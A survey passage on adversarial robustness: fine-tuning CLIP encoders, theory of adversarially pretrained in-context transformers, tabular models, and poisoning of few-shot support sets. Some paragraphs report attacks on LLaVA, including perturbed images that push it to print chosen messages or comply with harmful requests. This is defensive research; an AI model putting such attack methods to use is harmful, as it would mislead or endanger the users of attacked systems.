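Xing and colleagues' method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP with the loss that OpenAI used to train it. They collected a million captioned pictures from the web and processed them in batches of 256. Within a batch, each attacked picture has to match its own caption better than the 255 others, and each caption has to match its own picture. Every batch is in effect a new 256-way task, so AdvFLYP comes closer to averaging over tasks than training on one list of class names does. The full method also penalises changes in the probabilities, as PMG-AFT does, and changes in the features.

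Xing and colleagues credit the gain to following CLIP's original training in loss and data. Their comparisons suggest that the captions mattered most. All figures are averages over the 14 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Training data and loss | Robust |
|---|---|
| ImageNet with class names, TeCoA's loss | 32.17% |
| ImageNet with class names, CLIP's original loss | 31.23% |
| ImageNet with class names, PMG-AFT | 33.89% |
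| ImageNet with generated captions, CLIP's original loss and both penalties | 36.93% |
| Web pictures with their captions, CLIP's original loss and both penalties | 37.74% |

The original loss did not help on its own. Replacing the class names with captions that another vision-language model wrote for every ImageNet picture came with a gain of three points over PMG-AFT. Replacing the pictures added less than one point. The additional penalty on features probably does not account for the three-point gain, because it made no difference when Xing and colleagues added it to PMG-AFT. The amount of data also matters, and robust accuracy was 31.79% with 100,000 web pictures instead of a million.

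Captions helped less in QT-AFT, the method from *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, which combines them with feature matching. In tests by Cui and colleagues, QT-AFT was half a point more robust than FARE but one point less accurate on clean images. Captions may therefore help mainly when they replace a narrow list of class names, which FARE does not use.

### Which movements of the embedding to prevent

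Cui and colleagues explain the difference between matching features and matching probabilities geometrically. Let Δ be the movement of a picture's embedding, scaled to length 1, away from its original position. Feature matching penalises |Δ|², so a movement costs the same in every direction. For small movements, matching probabilities costs approximately

$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\big[(u_i-u_j)\cdot\Delta\big]^2$$

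where u_i is the text vector of name i, also scaled to length 1, and p_i the probability that the original model gives it. Suppose that the probabilities are 0.9 for red fox and 0.1 for grey fox. Only the direction between those two names then counts. A movement that makes the picture look less like "an animal at night" costs nothing if it leaves the comparison between the two foxes unchanged, but it would matter to a user whose task is to separate night pictures from day pictures.

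AGFT matches probabilities in this way, using the original model's output instead of hard labels. Cui and colleagues' method, TRAG, looks for important directions beyond the listed names. It measures how the text vector of a known sentence moves when the numbers representing its words change slightly, and penalises image embeddings most for moving in the same directions. Sentences that fit the clean image have more influence on the penalty.

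TRAG has the highest clean and robust accuracy of the fine-tuned models in the second block of the table. Its robust accuracy is almost nine points higher than AGFT's on ImageNet, which both methods used for training, but averages one point higher on the 15 unseen datasets.

All these methods train only the image encoder. When Xing and colleagues also trained the text encoder, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.74% to 33.89%. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) still argues for a robust text encoder, to resist attacks on text inputs, and trains it with a similar loss. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes a training-free defence that perturbs each input image at test time to counteract a possible attack. A fair test of such a defence needs an attacker who takes it into account.

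### Lost accuracy and fragile datasets

Every method in the table loses between 2.6 and 17 points of zero-shot accuracy, and the loss grows with the perturbation budget used in training. Across all 16 of Cui and colleagues' datasets, including ImageNet, the original CLIP has a clean accuracy of 65.60%. TRAG's clean accuracy is 63.66% when it is trained at 1/255 and 54.55% at 4/255. Its robust accuracy, tested at the same budget used in training, falls from 44.39% to 22.18%.

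The averages conceal large differences between datasets. These are some of the results for TRAG at 2/255:

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | TRAG, clean | TRAG, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (everyday objects) | 97.3% | 95.7% | 81.0% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 88.7% | 87.5% | 67.1% |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 87.3% | 84.2% | 58.9% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 83.5% | 62.8% | 19.9% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 58.6% | 45.3% | 11.4% |
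| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 43.7% | 22.8% | 11.2% |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 19.2% | 13.5% | 3.5% |

Robustness carries over best to pictures and classes like ImageNet's, which include many breeds of dog. It is weakest where classes differ only in fine detail, as car and aircraft models do, or where the pictures look unlike ordinary photographs. EuroSAT has ten classes, so 11.2% is hardly better than guessing. QT-AFT scored 1.6% on EuroSAT, although its average over all the datasets is higher than TeCoA's. The biologist could expect reasonable robustness when classifying foxes and badgers in daylight, but much less when telling apart closely related species of moth.

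Robust accuracy can also be low when the class names are familiar. Xing and colleagues tested PMG-AFT on variants of ImageNet at 1/255. Its robust accuracy was 39.42% on ImageNet, 9.61% on ObjectNet and 3.01% on ImageNet-A. ObjectNet shows household objects in odd positions and from odd angles, and ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that standard models misclassify. AdvFLYP, which had not trained on ImageNet, scored only about one point higher on each of these two variants. PMG-AFT's clean accuracy was also low, at 21.47% on ObjectNet and 12.32% on ImageNet-A, but the attack still removed more than half of its correct answers on ObjectNet and three quarters on ImageNet-A.

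### Captioning and question answering

Many systems that describe pictures or answer questions about them pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in two such systems, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, with their fine-tuned versions, changing nothing else. The table gives results for LLaVA with encoders fine-tuned at 4/255. CIDEr measures how closely a caption agrees with human-written captions, and it can exceed 100.

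| Encoder | Captions (CIDEr), clean | Captions, attack at 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

The robustness extends to captioning and question answering, even though fine-tuning used no captions or questions. It is only partial, since the attack still cuts both of FARE's scores by more than half. FARE's advantage on clean pictures fits the argument about length, because LLaVA receives the embeddings at their full length and its language model was trained on the original ones. Cui and colleagues report that TRAG's benefits also extend to captioning and question answering.

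The encoders do better against an attacker who wants one exact output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA print six chosen messages, such as advice to sell stocks, on 25 pictures each. With the original CLIP, the attack succeeded every time at 2/255. With either encoder fine-tuned at 4/255, it never succeeded, even at 4/255 and after 10,000 steps. Forcing an exact sentence is much harder than causing some error, so a system can resist this attack completely and still give wrong answers under an attack that aims only to cause errors.

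Models with robust encoders are also somewhat less reliable on unaltered pictures. On a test of whether LLaVA reports objects that are not in the picture, its F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false reports, fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA. Accuracy on science questions with pictures fell less, from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE and to 59.9% with TeCoA.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 15 using FARE. At 64/255, it complied with 36 and 23. They call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. With unperturbed images, LLaVA complied with 12 to 14 of the requests whichever encoder it used, and a more robust image encoder cannot be expected to change that.

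## Transformers that learn a new task from clean demonstrations

Unlike CLIP, which needs only the names of the classes to take on a new task, a transformer that learns in context needs labelled demonstrations in its prompt. For simplified versions of such transformers, theorists have calculated the lowest error any classifier could reach under attack and proved that a single pretrained model can get arbitrarily close to it on new tasks. Tests on real images are few and small, and their results are much more modest.

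This setting uses the general objective, but the model learns each task from a prompt instead of through fine-tuning. Each task supplies N clean demonstrations, the attacker perturbs only the query, and the weights stay fixed after pretraining. Every task has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, so the biologist could use the model to tell foxes from badgers but not to distinguish five species at once.

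### Attention without the softmax

Attention combines the items in a transformer's prompt, which are called tokens. In this theory, each token is one example, made up of the d values of an input followed by its label. The query has a 0 where its label would be. Ordinary attention takes the inner products of a token with the others, uses a softmax to turn them into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds up the other tokens with those weights. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the inner products directly as weights.

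This makes the model simple enough to analyse. Let G be the table of average products between the entries of the demonstrations:

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\begin{pmatrix}x_n\\ y_n\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_n\\ y_n\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}$$

One layer of linear attention then gives a query x the score

$$f(x)=b^{\top}G\,A\,x$$

where the vector b and the matrix A contain the trained weights. A positive score means class +1. Once the prompt is fixed, bᵀGA is a row of d numbers, so the layer acts as a linear classifier whose weights depend on the demonstrations. Pretraining determines how they depend on them.

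### Twenty tasks with one strong feature each

Kumano and colleagues published the first analysis of this setting at the ICLR conference in 2026. It builds on the common distinction between robust and non-robust features. A robust feature, such as an animal's shape, is strongly linked to the class, and a permitted perturbation cannot reverse it. A non-robust feature, such as a slight regularity in texture, also helps to predict the class but is so faint that a small perturbation can reverse it. Ordinary training produces classifiers that use both.

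Kumano and colleagues turn this into a family of d training tasks on inputs with d values. In task c, the c-th value equals the label. Every other value has the same sign as the label but a random size between 0 and λ. With d = 20 and λ = 0.1, each task has one strong feature of size 1 and 19 weak ones of average size 0.05.

Ordinary training of a linear classifier with weights limited to between 0 and 1 gives every feature a weight of 1. The average margin is then 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. An attacker who moves all 20 values by ε against the label lowers the margin by 20ε, so an ε of 0.0975, less than a tenth of the strong feature's value, reduces the average margin to zero.

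Adversarial training solves the problem for any one task. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 or more, the trained classifier puts all its weight on the strong feature and withstands any perturbation smaller than 1. But a classifier trained for task 1 uses only the first value, which lies between 0 and 0.1 in task 2, so the same attack of 0.098 nearly always reverses its prediction there.

No other choice of weights would make one linear classifier robust on all 20 tasks. Suppose the weights are non-negative and add up to S. Each weight applies to the strong feature in one task and to a weak feature in the other 19, so the clean margin, averaged over the tasks, is S × 1.95/20 = 0.0975S. The attack lowers the margin by εS in every task. If the budget ε is above 0.0975, the average margin is therefore negative, so the expected margin must be negative on at least one task. Negative weights lower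 the margin further, because they count the features against the label.

A simple nonlinear rule, outputting the sign of the value furthest from zero, is correct on all the tasks for any perturbation below 0.5. A linear classifier has no way to find out which feature is strong in the current task, but a transformer can get that information from its demonstrations.

### The weights that pretraining yields

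Kumano and colleagues calculated which b and A minimise the average loss on these tasks. The loss is the negative of the margin, and all trained weights must lie between 0 and 1.

Without attacks, the best b and A consist entirely of ones. The entries of the row bᵀGA are then all equal, whatever the demonstrations are. The demonstrations affect the size of the score but never its sign, so the transformer makes the same predictions as the ordinary linear classifier and fails at the same budget of 0.098.

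With attacks of exactly that size during pretraining, b still consists of ones, but A becomes the identity matrix with a row of zeros added. The weight on feature k is now

$$w_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(y_n+\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_{n,i}\Big)\,x_{n,k}$$

The bracket has the same sign as the label, so w_k measures how strongly feature k varies with the label in the demonstrations. With many demonstrations, the strong feature gets a weight of 2.95 and each weak feature gets 0.148, about a twentieth as much. The average margin is 3.09, and the attack reduces it by less than 0.6. An attacker would need a budget of about 0.54 to reduce the average margin to zero.

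The formula does not refer to any particular training task. Kumano and colleagues also trained the model by stochastic gradient descent, which produced the weights they had calculated.

With a pretraining budget of up to about 0.074, adversarial pretraining gives exactly the same weights as ordinary pretraining. From about 0.94, the best weights are all zero and the model is useless. This failure starts at smaller budgets when there are more weak features. For d = 1,000 it starts at about 0.27, although the rule based on the largest value still works up to 0.5. The limitation is therefore in the one-layer architecture, since the tasks still have a robust solution.

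### Tasks with other combinations of features

The test tasks may look quite different from the training tasks. They can have several robust features of typical size α, many non-robust features of typical size β, and features unrelated to the label. Kumano and colleagues prove bounds on the expected margin under attack for all such tasks that meet some conditions on how the features vary together.

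The main difference between the two models is that the ordinarily pretrained one weights all features equally, whereas the adversarially pretrained one weights each feature roughly in proportion to its size. Suppose a task has one robust feature of 160 pixel levels and 100 non-robust features of 8 levels, and the attacker can move each by 16 levels. With equal weights, the margin is 160 + 100 × 8 = 960, and the attack removes 101 × 16 = 1,616, so the prediction flips. With weights in proportion to size, the margin is 160² + 100 × 8² = 32,000, and the attack removes 16 × (160 + 100 × 8) = 15,360, which is less than half the margin, so the prediction holds.

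In general, for an attack about as large as a non-robust feature, the ordinary model fails once non-robust features outnumber robust ones by more than about α/β to one. The adversarially pretrained model tolerates a ratio of up to about (α/β)². For the sizes in the example, these limits are 20 and 400, ignoring constants that the theory does not specify. Irrelevant features hurt the ordinary model even more than non-robust ones, because the attacker can change them but they add nothing to the margin. The adversarially pretrained model gives irrelevant features much less weight if there are enough demonstrations to identify them.

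The same paper tests the calculated weights on pairs of classes from three image collections, without any pretraining on images. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, averaged over all 45 pairs of classes. The budget was 0.15 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.1 for the other two.

| Pretraining | Handwritten digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% / 4% | 91% / 20% | 68% / 21% |
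| Adversarial | 93% / 72% | 89% / 62% | 64% / 34% |

The gains are large, but the robust model beats the 50% expected from guessing between two classes only on digits and clothing, not on CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack budget of 0.1, about 25 pixel levels, is three times the usual size for CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues also used labelled training images to prepare the data, flipping the sign of every pixel that was negatively correlated with the label. This fixed the sign of each weight in advance, so the transformer only had to determine its size.

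The analysis also applies to fine-tuning, which destroyed the robustness of some pretrained networks and preserved that of others. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the robust transformer on clean data from one task. If only b is trainable, b keeps its robust value. If only A is trainable, the best A for clean data is again all ones, and the transformer loses its robustness. In-context learning avoids this loss because it changes neither A nor b.

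### Tasks that differ by a rotation

A positive expected margin does not guarantee high accuracy. If half of all queries have a margin of +3 and the other half −1, the average is +1, but the classifier is wrong half the time. Kumano points out this weakness of the earlier theory in a later paper that directly analyses the error rate of transformers with several layers.

In the new model, every task draws points from the same Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Each input is x = yUa, where a is a point from this distribution, y is the class (+1 or −1), and U is a rotation that may include a reflection. Each task has its own random rotation, which the transformer has to infer from the demonstrations. There are infinitely many rotations, so the chance of meeting a test task during pretraining is zero, and memorising the training tasks would not help.

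The yardstick is the robust Bayes error, the lowest error under attack that any classifier could reach on the task, even one designed with full knowledge of μ, Σ and U. For an ℓ2 budget of ε√d, the linear classifier with weights Uh reaches it, where

$$h=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau\,\|h\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt d$$

The number τ is zero when there is no attack and grows with the budget. Like the penalty λ in R2-D2's ridge regression, it discourages large weights. The budget must be smaller than the length of μ, or the attacker could completely cancel the difference between the classes.

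Suppose a task has two features, with μ = (0.2, 1), Σ = diag(0.01, 1) and no rotation. The first feature has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it predicts the class correctly almost 98% of the time. The second has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and predicts it correctly 84% of the time. For a budget of 0.387, τ is 0.5 and the weights are h = (0.2/0.51, 1/1.5) = (0.39, 0.67). The best classifier for clean data has τ = 0 and weights (0.2/0.01, 1/1) = (20, 1).

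| Classifier | Weights | Error on clean queries | Error on attacked queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (20, 1) | 1.3% | 89% |
| Robust | (0.39, 0.67) | 13% | 25% |
| Second feature only | (0, 1) | 16% | 27% |

The standard classifier depends almost entirely on the first feature. An attacker uses nearly the whole budget on that feature and moves its mean from 0.2 to about −0.19, which makes most predictions wrong. The first feature is by far the better predictor on clean data, but it is non-robust in the sense given earlier. The robust classifier still gives it some weight, and does slightly better than a classifier that ignores it.

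The errors follow from a formula that holds for any weights h, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

$$\text{error}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu^{\top}h-\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|h\|_2}{\sqrt{h^{\top}\Sigma h}}\right)$$

For the robust classifier, the numerator is 0.745 − 0.387 × 0.773 = 0.446 and the denominator is 0.668, which gives Φ(−0.67), or 25%.

No other classifier can do better than h under attack. An attacker can shift every input of class +1 by −τh and every input of class −1 by +τh, which uses exactly the full budget. In the example, this changes the mean from (0.2, 1) to (0.004, 0.67). The attacked data are still Gaussian, with the same covariance and the new mean Σh. The best classifier for ordinary Gaussian data multiplies the mean by Σ⁻¹, which here gives h. Even someone who knew that the attacker would always use this shift could therefore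 not improve on h, and no other attack within the budget raises the error of h any further.

### Why more layers help

A linear transformer has to construct these weights from its demonstrations, without knowing U. In Kumano's construction, each layer changes only the last entry of every token. Call this entry s. It starts as the label for a demonstration and as 0 for the query. Each layer then updates it for every token j:

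$$s_j\;\leftarrow\; s_j+\frac{\xi}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}s_n\,(x_n\cdot x_j)$$

where ξ is a trained number. After the last layer, the query's entry is the model's score.

After one layer, the score is ξ times the inner product of the query with the average of the labelled demonstrations. With many demonstrations, this amounts to using the weights μ, rotated by U. The first layer also changes the demonstrations' entries, and the second layer uses the changed values. Its weights are 2ξμ + ξ²(Σ + μμᵀ)μ, which is a combination of μ and Σμ. Each further layer adds another power of Σ, so a model with L layers can combine μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ.

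The robust weights are always a combination of the first r of these vectors. When the features vary independently, r is the number of distinct variances among the features whose mean is not zero. In the example, the variances are 0.01 and 1, so r = 2, and h is about 1.97μ − 1.31Σμ, which two layers are enough to produce. Kumano proves that L ≥ r layers always suffice and that the error then exceeds the robust Bayes error by an amount of order 1/N.

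Transformers with fewer layers may still perform almost as well. In the example, the one-layer weights (0.2, 1) misclassify 15% of clean queries and 26% of attacked ones, both within two percentage points of the robust classifier's error rates. In Kumano's simulations with r = 10, two layers were also nearly optimal.

### Adversarial and ordinary pretraining compared

That suitable weights exist does not mean that training will find them. Kumano's main theorem concerns the weights that minimise the average loss under attack over T pretraining tasks. On any task in the family, with high probability, their error exceeds the robust Bayes error by at most a constant times

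$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N$$

The first term comes from the limited number of pretraining tasks and the second from the limited number of demonstrations. Both numbers must grow for the guarantee to hold, because a longer prompt cannot make up for too few pretraining tasks. Unlike the bounds for shared representations, this one requires no adversarial training on the target task.

The constant depends on the number of features, the depth and the data, so the theorem gives no usable figure for a particular model. It also assumes that training finds the true minimum. Kumano removes that assumption only for models with two layers and r of at most 2, where training adjusts a single matrix in the last layer by gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

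With ordinary pretraining, if r is at least 2 and there is any attack, the error under attack stays above the robust Bayes error by a fixed amount, even with unlimited pretraining tasks and demonstrations. More clean data only brings the model closer to the standard classifier, whose weights are Σ⁻¹μ. In the two-feature example, the error under attack is 89% and the robust Bayes error is 25%, a gap of 64 percentage points.

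When r = 1, ordinary pretraining is enough. If all informative features are equally noisy, Σ⁻¹μ and (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ point in the same direction and give the same predictions. In this theory, adversarial pretraining is therefore necessary only because some features are small but reliable while others are large but noisy. Real images presumably contain many such differences.

Kumano's simulations with 100 features, ten of them informative, fit these predictions. The table shows results for ten-layer models pretrained on 1,000 tasks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

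| Demonstrations | Ordinary pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% / 63.5% | 84.8% / 67.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% / 52.8% | 92.4% / 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% / 45.1% | 93.6% / 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% / 45.1% | 94.0% / 77.6% |

With ten demonstrations, the ordinary and adversarially pretrained models differ little. As the prompt grows, the ordinary model becomes more accurate on clean queries and less accurate on attacked ones, probably because longer prompts let it better use the small, reliable features that an attacker can reverse. Its robust accuracy also varied widely between runs. At 100 demonstrations, the standard deviation was about 16 points, compared with 0.1 points for the adversarially pretrained model.

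### The cost in clean accuracy

Both papers prove that robustness lowers accuracy on clean queries. In the rotation model, this happens whenever r is at least 2, even with more data. In the earlier two-feature example, robustness raises the clean error from 1.3% to 13%.

Kumano and colleagues give a different example, in which the robust feature is sometimes wrong. Suppose it is 20 times as large as each non-robust feature but agrees with the label in only 90% of examples, whereas the non-robust features always agree. In the ordinary model, more than about 20 non-robust features together outweigh the robust feature, and the model classifies every clean query correctly. The adversarially pretrained model gives the robust feature so much more weight that it takes about 320 non-robust features to outweigh it. With fewer, the model misclassifies the 10% of clean queries on which the robust feature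 is wrong.

In these examples, the trade-off comes from the data. In the rotation model, the robust classifier is the best possible under attack, so no better architecture or training could recover the lost clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

### The cost in demonstrations

Robust predictions can also require a longer prompt. Kumano proves that, under certain conditions, one demonstration is enough to get within a fixed distance of the lowest clean error, but getting equally close to the robust Bayes error requires a number of demonstrations that grows as √d.

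A calculation shows how this happens. Suppose there are d = 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the mean vector μ has length 100. The attacker's budget is 98. The classifier uses the average of N labelled demonstrations as its weights. The noise in that average has a length of about 100/√N and is nearly perpendicular to μ, so the weights point in a slightly different direction from μ. The margins below are for weights scaled to length 1.

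| Demonstrations | Mean clean margin | Mean margin under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7 | −27.3 | 0% |
| 25 | 98.06 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 100 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 93% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 2 | 98% |

Individual margins vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 1, so a single demonstration gives practically perfect clean accuracy. Under attack, the best possible mean margin is 2, so an error in direction that lowers the margin by 2 out of 100 eliminates it. This reduction is about √d/(2N), so the number of demonstrations, N, has to grow in proportion to √d to keep it small. Schmidt and colleagues had found the same dependence on √d for the number of training examples on a single task.

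The theorem assumes that the budget comes within a constant distance of cancelling μ altogether, as 98 does out of 100. With a budget of 50, one demonstration would be enough, leaving a margin of about 21. The extra demonstrations are therefore needed to withstand attacks close to the limit of what is possible, and weaker attacks may require few or none.

The earlier paper finds a similar drawback for its one-layer model when the robust feature agrees with the label only slightly more often than it disagrees. A short prompt may then, by chance, contain more examples where the feature disagrees with the label than agrees, and it is the adversarially pretrained model that performs worse as a result.

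### Softmax transformers on photographs

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention, to which none of the theorems apply. Each task was to tell apart two classes of photographs, with 50 demonstrations of each class in the prompt. Each run set aside ten classes and tested the model on all 45 pairs of them. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Pretraining | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, robust | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust |
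|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy by 25 points on Tiny ImageNet and by almost 39 on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of 256 kinds of object. Robustness therefore carries over to new classes in a nonlinear transformer, even when all the demonstrations are clean. The robustness on Tiny ImageNet may be of limited use, however, because robust accuracy was only 52.8%, barely better than the 50% of a model that always gives the same answer, and clean accuracy fell by more than ten points. Both measures were better on Caltech-256.

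Kumano reduced each picture of 64 by 64 pixels to 512 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training images vary most, and gave the transformers these numbers instead of the pixels. The attacker changed the numbers directly, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 × √512, or about 2.26. A change of that size, spread evenly over all the pixel values of the picture, would alter each by about 5 levels. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows a change of 8 levels in every value, which has an ℓ2 length of about 3.5 and so exceeds the attacker's budget.

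Kumano used ten steps of PGD in pretraining and tested with two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, running each for 100 steps. One is the version of PGD that raises the classification loss, and the other searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The remaining two were unsuitable because one needs more than two classes and the other, Square Attack, needs the layout of an image. Both attacks that Kumano used rely on gradients, so these tests are less likely to detect gradient masking than the full set would be.

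### In-context learners already in use

Some transformers that learn in context are already practical tools for tables of data. TabPFNv2 and TabICL, for example, take a table of labelled rows as their prompt and classify new rows. Their developers pretrained them on many artificial tables, without adversarial attacks. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked the new rows and left the labelled ones clean. The perturbed rows had to remain plausible. For example, a salary could not become negative.

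On a dataset of credit applications, robust accuracy was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, counting only rows of the class that the attacker wants to disguise. The most robust of the specialised models, which were trained on that task alone, scored 52.6% without adversarial training. This agrees with the theory's prediction that ordinary pretraining leaves in-context learners vulnerable to attack, even when it covers a wide variety of tasks.

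Djilani and colleagues then tried two defences. Adversarially fine-tuning the weights on the task at hand helped little. Replacing demonstrations step by step with attacked versions, without changing the weights, worked better, raising robust accuracy on the credit data from 9.9% to 41.2%. The best specialised model reached 81.5% with adversarial training.

The success of attacked demonstrations does not contradict Kumano and colleagues' proof that adding perturbations to the demonstrations fails to make their ordinary model robust. That model gives every feature the same weight whatever its prompt contains, so no change to the prompt could help, whereas TabPFNv2 depends on its prompt in a much more complex way. The theorem also concerns perturbations that are fixed in advance, while the defence kept generating new attacks as the prompt changed. Neither defence tests the theory's central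 idea, adversarial pretraining across many tasks, and nobody appears to have tried that on a tabular model of this size.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The rotation model allows for infinitely many new tasks, but they are all equally difficult. A rotation changes neither the distances between points nor the length of a perturbation, so every task has the same robust Bayes error, and the best classifiers differ only in direction. The transformer only has to find that direction. For the biologist, telling foxes from badgers may be easy and telling apart two closely related species of moth very hard, and the tasks may also differ in which features separate the classes and how much noise there is. Kumano names tasks with their own means and covariances, and non-Gaussian data, as the next steps for the theory.

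Handling test tasks that differ from the pretraining tasks is difficult even without an attack on the query. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) study linear transformers that predict a number instead of a class, and let an adversary shift the distribution of test tasks by up to ρ. They conclude that larger models tolerate larger shifts, and that the number of extra demonstrations needed to keep the same performance grows as ρ². Their bound does not clearly support the second conclusion. One of its terms is proportional to ρ²/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations, so it stays constant only if N grows as ρ⁴. Another term grows with ρ and does not depend on N, so a longer prompt cannot reduce it.

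The other open question is scale. The six-layer models saw at most 236 classes of small pictures in pretraining, and Kumano writes that the approach's practical value is unknown for models as large as today's large pretrained models. According to both papers, probably only large companies could afford the adversarial pretraining, and these companies might recover the cost through licences or usage fees.

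## Attacks on the examples that define a new task

Under the general objective, the attacker can change the query but not the support set or the demonstrations. Kumano's guarantee for transformers, for example, holds only if the demonstrations are clean. But the biologist may have downloaded the 25 photographs from an archive that anyone can upload to. An attacker who alters some of them changes the resulting classifier, and can cause errors on every later photograph without altering any of those. This attack is called poisoning.

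### The attacker's objective

Let ℬ(S) be the collection of support sets that the attacker can produce from the genuine set S. The attacker looks for the one that does the most damage on average:

$$\max_{S'\in\mathcal{B}(S)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[L\big(F_{A(\theta,S')},\,x,\,y\big)\Big]$$

Because one altered support set has to work for all queries, the attacker maximises the average loss over them, whereas a query attack maximises the loss on each query separately. The attacker also has to act before the queries arrive, and so must estimate the average loss from other pictures of the same classes.

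The computation also differs, because every change to S produces a new classifier, so each step of PGD has to repeat the adaptation and pass the gradient back through it. To train against such attacks, a developer would average this maximum over tasks and support sets and minimise the result over θ, which would require those repeated adaptations in every update.

The budget that defines ℬ(S) can limit how far each example moves, how many examples change, or both.

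### Poisoned support sets

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, let the attacker change at most k of the 25 support images in a 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet task, each by up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker could not see the queries, so it maximised the adapted model's loss on the unaltered support images instead. It chose which images to change one at a time, trying each remaining image and keeping the most damaging one, until it had k.

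The table gives MAML's accuracy on clean queries after one and after ten fine-tuning steps. It covers only tasks where MAML's accuracy was above 55% before the attack.

| Images changed | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 22.8% |

Adding random noise of the same size to ten images lowered accuracy by only about one point. With ten deliberately altered images, MAML was less accurate (23.4%) than a network fine-tuned from random weights (27.5%), so the attack had removed the whole benefit of meta-learning. Accuracy was higher with ten fine-tuning steps than with one for every number of altered images tested, by 15 points with five altered images and by about 7 with ten.

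Xu and colleagues also altered images of one class to cause errors on another. This worked on MAML and on SNAIL, a model that processes the labelled examples as a sequence, but had hardly any effect on ProtoNet. This is probably because ProtoNet averages each class separately, so altering one class's images does not change another class's prototype.

A larger support set does not remove the problem. In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) attacked tasks with up to 500 support images. The model they attacked, Simple CNAPs, compares a query with class averages, as ProtoNet does, but also uses the support set to adjust its feature network. They altered 20% of the images in each class, changing each pixel by up to 5% of its range (about 13 levels). They computed the changes using one set of queries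 and measured accuracy on others.

| Task images | No attack | Images attacked separately | Images attacked jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 65.3% | 7.2% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 50.6% | 8.9% |
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 42.8% | 14.8% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 78.7% | 27.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% | 85.8% | 68.9% |

The joint attack solves the objective above. For the middle column, Oldewage and colleagues computed ordinary adversarial examples, as if each image were a query, and put them into the support set. Wang and colleagues did something similar during adaptation when they made γ_in positive, because that term also raises the loss on the perturbed images themselves. Such training therefore exposes a model only to the weaker form of poisoning.

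The joint attack lost its advantage over attacking images separately when the attacker did not have the target's network. In one test on CIFAR-100, the attacker could change half the support images by a very large 30% of the pixel range. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 3.6% on the network used to compute the attack, but only from 40.1% to 28.9% on a slightly different one. Attacking the images separately did about as much damage on that second network, lowering accuracy to 29.9%. Oldewage and colleagues conclude that poor transfer prevents real-world use of the attack. Poor transfer gives less protection to developers who build on a public feature network, because the attacker can download it too.

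### Whether training on attacked queries helps

The models in these experiments had ordinary meta-training, so the figures don't show whether adversarial querying would have protected them. For ProtoNet, a bound gives a partial answer. If no permitted change to an image can move its feature vector by more than M, an attacker who changes k of the n support images in each class can move each prototype by at most kM/n. The query's distance to each prototype then changes by at most kM/n, so the difference between two such distances changes by at most 2kM/n. An attack on the query can change the same difference by up to 2M.

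If adversarial querying makes M small for support images as well as for queries, it should limit both attacks. For any single query, the bound for poisoning is smaller than the bound for attacking the query when k is less than n. This argument applies only to ProtoNet, and nobody appears to have tested it. In MAML and Simple CNAPs, the support set also changes the features, which gives the attacker another way to do damage.

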